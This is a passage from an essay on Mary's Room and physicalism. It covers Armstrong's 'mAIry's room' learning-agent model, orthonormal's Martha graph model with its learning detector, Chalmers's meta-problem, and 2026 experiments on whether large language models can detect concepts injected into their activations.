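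Chalmers avoids this problem because he does not dispute that physical causes can explain all behaviour, but he faces another. If physical causes can explain all behaviour, they can explain why people say that consciousness is not physical, and consciousness itself seems irrelevant to the explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* calls this a real problem for any non-physicalist theory. mAIry illustrates it, because if purple does look some way to the machine, it would have given the same report without that experience.

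### Why experience should have to be undergone

Armstrong's formula, that knowing all about a state does not put you in the state, is true of nearly everything. A commenter on *Seeing Red* turned this into an objection. If another Mary were shut away to learn everything about nuclear fusion, nobody would say her knowledge was incomplete until a fusion reaction took place inside her. Similarly, a description of photosynthesis will not make you photosynthesise, but being able to photosynthesise would not improve your understanding of it. Heart attacks look like an exception, because somebody who has never had one might know everything about them except how they feel. But the missing knowledge there is about a felt quality, as it is in the original Mary case.

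So the physicalist can't just say that Mary has never been in the state, because the same is true of the fusion scientist, who is missing nothing. The commenter added that if physicalism is true, everything should have a complete objective description, including the way brains produce a subjective point of view. Mary has that description, so she should understand how brains do this.

Ismael and Rovelli's example of a broken computer does not meet the objection. Their computer can tell whether other computers are broken. If it breaks down itself, it enters a new state, and being in that state is different from knowing about it. But the computer need not understand breakdowns any better after having one. Ismael and Rovelli also say that there is a kind of knowledge of one's own states that comes only from being in them, and that this knowledge takes a physical form. The example doesn't support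 that claim about experience.

Another reply in the same discussion said the difference arises because the human brain cannot inspect and alter its own states in enough detail. Members of a species that could describe their neural states to one another and recreate them from the description, like a community of self-modifying mAIrys, would see no puzzle in Mary's story. But a listener would still have to *have* the experience, so the objection survives.

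A better answer is that we form our concepts of fusion and of how purple looks in different ways. Fusion does not happen in the part of us that thinks about it, and our concept of it comes from descriptions and measurements. We form our ordinary concept of how purple looks by seeing purple and keeping a trace of it. If a machine had the same design, and only perceptual input could create that trace, it would have to see purple to think about it in that way, but it would not have to undergo fusion to think about fusion. So there is a physical reason why experience might be the exception.

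This explains why mAIry would lack a concept in the room, but leaves open whether the concept, once mAIry has it, reveals a property that its knowledge of physics left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Brie Gertler, who thinks that a dualist can explain why having an experience is the most direct way to know it and a physicalist can't. The machine at least suggests how a physicalist explanation could begin. Some philosophers go further and accept that only someone who has had the right experience can fully understand certain physical facts. They still hold that everything is physical, but deny that an objective description could give a complete understanding of it. Critics question what makes such facts physical.

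### A machine that says red just looks red

Twenty-three years before Armstrong's essay, Chalmers described a machine that perceives its surroundings, can reflect on what it perceives, and would talk about colour much as we do. If asked how it knows that there is a red tricycle over there, it would probably say that it just sees the tricycle, and that the tricycle just looks red. It would probably not reply that sensors 78 to 84 were active, because a sensible designer would not give it such details. Even if we explained that red puts it into one state and blue into another, it would still seem a brute fact to the machine that red looks one way and blue another, and it might start to wonder why heat feels *this* way.

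Armstrong's account does not fully explain why mAIry would say "wow". Learning networks change their weights whenever they meet something new, and most of them do not say "wow", so the changes alone are not enough. Chalmers gives his machine a reason to find red puzzling: it can report which colour it sees without access to how it knows. mAIry does have that access, through its complete knowledge of itself. To be puzzled in the same way, it would need a direct route from seeing purple to judging how purple looks that did not pass through its knowledge of n_p.

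Chalmers does not think that his machine helps the physicalist, because the explanation of the machine's claims works whether or not it is conscious. In his words, "consciousness is surprising, but claims about consciousness are not". He contrasts consciousness with God. People could support belief in God by pointing to the order of nature, but once they had another explanation of that order, they no longer needed God to explain it. Nobody introduced consciousness to explain behaviour. The experience of seeing a red rose is itself one of the things to be explained, and a full account of why someone talks about it leaves the experience unexplained.

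Chalmers has kept to this view. Chalmers (2018) coined the term "meta-problem" for the task of explaining why people say that consciousness is hard to explain, and argued that everyone faces it, whatever they think consciousness is. He also repeated there that if he were a materialist he would be an illusionist, someone who thinks that consciousness, as we usually conceive of it, is an illusion. An illusionist can say that nothing is left to explain once we have explained people's judgments about consciousness. Armstrong can't easily say this, because he concludes that qualia are "very real". He needs to show that the events in mAIry *are* an experience of purple, and explaining the machine's remarks does not show this.

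### What is left for Mary to do

Physicalists can fairly reply that the dualist has changed the argument. Jackson's story was supposed to refute physicalism from a premise both sides accept, that Mary discovers something on leaving the room. If a dualist now says that a physical machine could behave just as Mary does and still lack experience, the case against physicalism depends on that further claim. A critic made this complaint about Martha in a LessWrong thread where somebody had quoted Chalmers's passage. If the dualist needs a separate argument to show that she has no qualia, and that argument is sufficient by itself, then Mary's Room adds nothing.

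The critic had in mind the argument from zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to us but have no experience. According to this argument, if we can conceive of zombies without contradiction, they are possible, and if they are possible, the physical facts do not determine the facts about experience. The argument doesn't require anyone to leave a room or learn anything.

Tom McClelland reached a similar conclusion by another route in *The Knowledge Argument Is Either Indefensible or Redundant* (2019). He starts from the objection that we think Mary would learn something only because we don't know the physics she knows. Defenders of Jackson reply that we know what *kind* of facts any future science will contain, and that she could not learn what red is like from facts of that kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClelland answers with a dilemma. If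 the defenders have no good reasons for their reply, we should not accept the knowledge argument. If they do, those reasons are enough to defeat physicalism without Mary.

The first half of the dilemma is convincing, because a defender who cannot explain why the missing physics would not help is only reporting an intuition. The second half is less convincing, because Mary's story may be part of what persuades people that physical facts are of the wrong kind. A story can be evidence for a general principle even if the principle, once established, does not depend on it. But the dualist then has to trust the intuition about Mary while admitting that a machine with no experience might express the same intuition for purely physical reasons.

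A dualist who turns to the zombie argument still faces the main physicalist reply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both arguments start from a gap in what we can know or conceive and infer a gap in the world, although one may succeed even if the other fails. The old-fact view challenges that inference in both cases, because if our physical and phenomenal concepts are independent, we could conceive of zombies whether or not they are possible.

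## Simple artificial minds as a way to work on philosophical questions

The full title of Armstrong's essay ends with "AI reasoning to solve philosophical problems", by which he means that people can reason about simple AI agents. They build an agent that behaves in the puzzling way, find out what causes the behaviour in the agent, and ask whether anything puzzling remains. The fullest earlier attempt to treat Mary this way is the series that orthonormal posted on LessWrong in May 2011.

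### Explaining the reaction

In *Seeing Red*, the first post of the series, orthonormal describes the method as standard practice in the mathematical sciences. If you don't understand a phenomenon, you look for a simpler system that shows it and work out how it arises there. Here the phenomenon is our confidence that Mary would exclaim. So orthonormal sets aside whether qualia exist and asks what kind of mental process would make somebody in Mary's position announce a discovery. LessWrong writers call this "dissolving" a question, which means trying to explain why people find it compelling, in the hope that no question remains afterwards.

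The model has to react as Mary does for a genuine reason, not because its designer programmed in that reaction. For example, a program written to print "wow" at its first purple pixel wouldn't help explain why Mary reacts as she does.

To decide what the model needed, orthonormal looked at which experiences seem ineffable, meaning that people feel they know them well but can't put them into words. If Mary had never counted past 100 and today counted 113 sheep, nobody would expect her to exclaim, "Oh, so that's what 113 looks like!" If she ate pineapple for the first time, she might rave about the taste, but not about digesting it. We count large numbers consciously, and we are hardly conscious of digestion. Colours and tastes are processed mostly unconsciously, but we are conscious of the result. The model therefore needs a conscious part, an unconscious part and the ability to learn.

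One commenter thought "dissolving" was the wrong word, because whether Mary can learn something about red things only through her eyes is a meaningful question that should have an answer. The commenter thought orthonormal was instead attacking the intuition that the answer is yes, which was still worth doing. That description seems better, because if something would cause the intuition whether or not it was true, we have less reason to trust it, but we have not shown that it is false.

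Orthonormal wrote that academic philosophers had not yet adopted this approach. Lewis's 1983 machine is a clear exception, but it lacks a part that would report a discovery, which orthonormal's model adds.

### Martha and the search that finds nothing

The model is an imaginary creature called Martha, whose mind is a graph. Its nodes stand for things like concepts, memories, emotions and actions, and connections of different strengths join them. No inner observer reads the graph. When the hunger node is active, that just means the nodes for finding and eating food become more active and some others become less active.

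New information can rearrange the graph. Orthonormal suggests picturing nodes that push each other apart and connections that pull them together, so that one new connection sometimes moves many nodes. The example closely follows *Star Wars*. Martha believes that the villain killed the hero's father, and she expects the hero to take revenge. When she learns that the villain is the father, the two nodes merge and her other beliefs change too. The hero's old teacher must have lied, and killing the villain would no longer make a simple happy ending.

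Only a small part of the graph connects to language, and orthonormal calls this part conscious. The proposed reason why the part is small is that evolution favours telling others that a food tastes good, but not describing how you are digesting it. Most of Martha's colour vision lies outside the conscious part. A large unconscious process detects red objects and strengthens the links between conscious nodes such as "apple" and "red", but Martha cannot describe how it works.

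Martha also has a learning detector, which starts when the conscious part of her mind changes on a large scale. It traces the changes back to the new node or connection that caused them, and produces the thought "I just learned X". In the story, X is that the villain is the hero's father. The detector is useful because news that rearranges Martha's mind would probably rearrange her friends' minds too, so it is worth telling them.

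Now suppose that Martha has never seen colour, but knows which objects are red and has an accurate model of her own graph. When she first sees something red, the following happens:

1. Her colour-vision processes, which are outside the conscious part, become active and form new connections with one another.
2. These connections pull on the conscious nodes for apples, fire engines and colour words, and the conscious part rearranges.
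3. The learning detector starts and looks for the new connection responsible.
4. It searches only the conscious part, where "apple" and "red" were connected already, and finds nothing new.
5. Martha reports that she has learned something about colours, but she cannot say what.

Martha could have predicted all of this, including the detector's mistake, and it would still have happened. Orthonormal compares her self-knowledge to a map of California, since drawing a new bridge on the map does not build a real one. Similarly, knowing that a picture is an optical illusion does not stop you from seeing the illusion. One commenter doubted that a mind with such complete self-knowledge would still feel that it had learned something, and suggested that we expect this only because we know ourselves so badly. Whether Martha would feel this depends on whether her self-knowledge can change what the detector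 does, and orthonormal designed her so that it can't.

The model also explains why counting sheep and digesting pineapple do not produce a feeling of ineffability. Counting 113 sheep adds a minor fact to the conscious part, so there is nothing mysterious to detect. Digesting a new food, such as pineapple, barely affects the conscious part, so the detector never starts. This counts in the model's favour, because one mechanism accounts for when people have the feeling and when they do not.

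### What the model leaves unexplained

A reader asked why a detector that finds nothing should signal to Martha that she has learned something, when it could just as well signal no change. Orthonormal answered that this is a contingent feature of the detector, and that with a different detector Martha would not be surprised. He compared it to déjà vu, which the model treats as a search for a matching memory that isn't there. Another reader asked how anyone could test the theory, and orthonormal had not yet thought deeply about what new predictions it made. So the Martha model offers a possible explanation of human surprise but has no experimental support of its own. That is enough for a physicalist who only wants to show that the surprise *could* have a physical cause.

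Martha also probably wouldn't be lost for words. One commenter argued that once her colour vision was working, new nodes for the main colours would form in the conscious part and merge with the nodes for colour words, so she could say confidently that she had learned what red looks like. The commenter thought something similar happens when adults acquire an extra sense, for instance by wearing a magnetic belt that gives them a sense of direction.

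This version is closer to the original story, in which Mary says that *this* is what red looks like, not just that she has learned something about colours. But in this version the detector has found something, so its failure can no longer explain why the discovery is so hard to describe. A different comment suggests another explanation. An operating system often gives a program a handle, a label that lets the program use stored data without opening it. If seeing red gave Martha such a handle, she could judge how similar red was to orange, but she could not unpack the experience into a description that would recreate it in somebody else.

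Pain is a harder case. One commenter objected that if qualia were only blind spots in a mind's knowledge of itself, it would be hard to explain why we shouldn't torture a simulated person who really felt pain. People don't object to torture on the grounds that the victim cannot inspect every part of their own mind. Orthonormal had tentatively suggested that the same sort of mechanism might explain familiar qualia as well as Mary's surprise, but soon wrote that this part of the series seemed much weaker than the rest.

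### Martha and mAIry compared

The Martha example mainly explains why the new knowledge seems indescribable, and the mAIry example explains why predicting an experience does not replace having it. The map of California also illustrates this second point, but Armstrong uses the parts of an actual learning system. Martha's graph has no learning rule, and orthonormal describes its rearrangements only by analogy.

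On the other hand, Martha's detector supplies something that mAIry lacks, a part that would turn a wave of weight changes into an announcement. But adding the detector to mAIry would not be enough. With mAIry's access to the whole network, the detector would trace the disturbance to n_p and could list every weight that had changed, and nothing about this would be ineffable.

To react as Mary does, mAIry would need a detector that could search only part of the network, however much mAIry knew about the rest. In the comments, orthonormal called this restricted search essential to anything like our qualia, and added that a mind might have a conscious and an unconscious part without it. Armstrong's model has no such detector. Adding one would bring the model closer to explaining why someone would call an event they had fully predicted a revelation.

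### Whether the formal model helped

Many LessWrong readers thought that *mAIry's room* had resolved the puzzle about Mary. The site's moderators featured it as a curated post, and their notice said that the puzzle now felt "pretty strongly dissolved". A reader who nominated it for the site's review of 2019 wrote that perhaps no other post had cleared up a confusion so crisply. But this reader's eyes had glazed over at the technical discussion, and they understood the post only after Chris Leong summarised it.

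Leong thought that the post was valuable for its simple distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge, but that readers had to get through "a wall of maths" to reach it. Another reader, who had already thought of the idea, valued the formal model for showing why the idea had to be true and how it worked mechanically. Armstrong replied that he could understand such ideas only by seeing the mathematics, but admitted that his posts could be easier to follow. Leong argued that a good verbal explanation can let readers run the model in their heads, but later conceded that this preference came partly from a personal view of how people get good at mathematics.

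Leong is right about the central step, because no one needs an equation to see that predicting a change is different from undergoing it. The formal details matter more where the words are misleading. Armstrong's claim that even an expected reward changes the agent sounds plausible, and only the TD-lambda formula shows when it fails, so someone who read only a summary could not have noticed. In the site's review, a nominator wrote that a key point of the post was that its mathematics dissolved a confusion. The nominator also asked someone else to check the mathematics more thoroughly, so at least one admirer was relying on a model they did not feel able to vouch for.

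The 88 people who voted on 116 posts in the LessWrong 2019 Review were less enthusiastic. Counting only the 61 voters with at least 1,000 karma (points members earn when others vote for their contributions), *mAIry's room* tied for 97th place. The voters were helping to choose essays for a book, so a low rank doesn't mean they had found a mistake.

The readers' relief is not strong evidence either. Chalmers warned that explaining why people talk about consciousness is "satisfying only for about half a minute". Readers who felt their confusion had gone may have understood the answer, or may have stopped thinking about what the model leaves out.

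### AI systems that do philosophy themselves

Armstrong does not discuss whether AI systems could do philosophy themselves. Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, worries that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas could waste most of what the future might offer. Dai doubts that an AI could safely learn philosophy by imitating people, because there are few examples of people inventing new arguments, and nobody can observe how those arguments change the way they think. Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, and puts the chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions at about 60%. These answers would be hard to verify. The essay credits Carl Shulman with a plan to train AIs to reason in different ways, see which do best on questions with checkable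 answers, and then ask those AIs the philosophical questions. But the best way to reason about physics may not be the best way to reason about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog also considers a difficulty much like Mary's, that an AI might have to be conscious to understand consciousness, and proposes that in that case we should build conscious AIs, though we would then need a way to tell whether they were conscious.

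Researchers have begun to test how well AI systems can report their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) studied two large language models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. For each of 821 concepts, such as bread or volcanoes, they measured how a model's internal activity differed between prompts about the concept and neutral prompts. They then added this difference to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Neither model reported a thought in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). When a concept was injected, the detection rate depended on the layer of the network used, ranging from 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent answers for Qwen and from 4.3% to 31.7% for Llama. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of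 the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Of Qwen's wrong answers about the concept, 74.8% were "apple".

Like Martha, the models can often report that something has happened inside them but not what, although Martha admits that she doesn't know and Qwen says "apple". The experiment suggests that a real network can report a change without identifying it, even when nobody has deliberately built in a detector. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models also reported injected thoughts when the prompt merely told them that they were obsessed with a concept, so the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Either way, this is far from mAIry's self-knowledge, which is complete by stipulation, and the experiment cannot show whether a machine that knew itself so well would still say "wow". The injections also left the models' weights unchanged,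 and the concepts were common English words that would have appeared many times in the training data, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to seeing purple for the first time.
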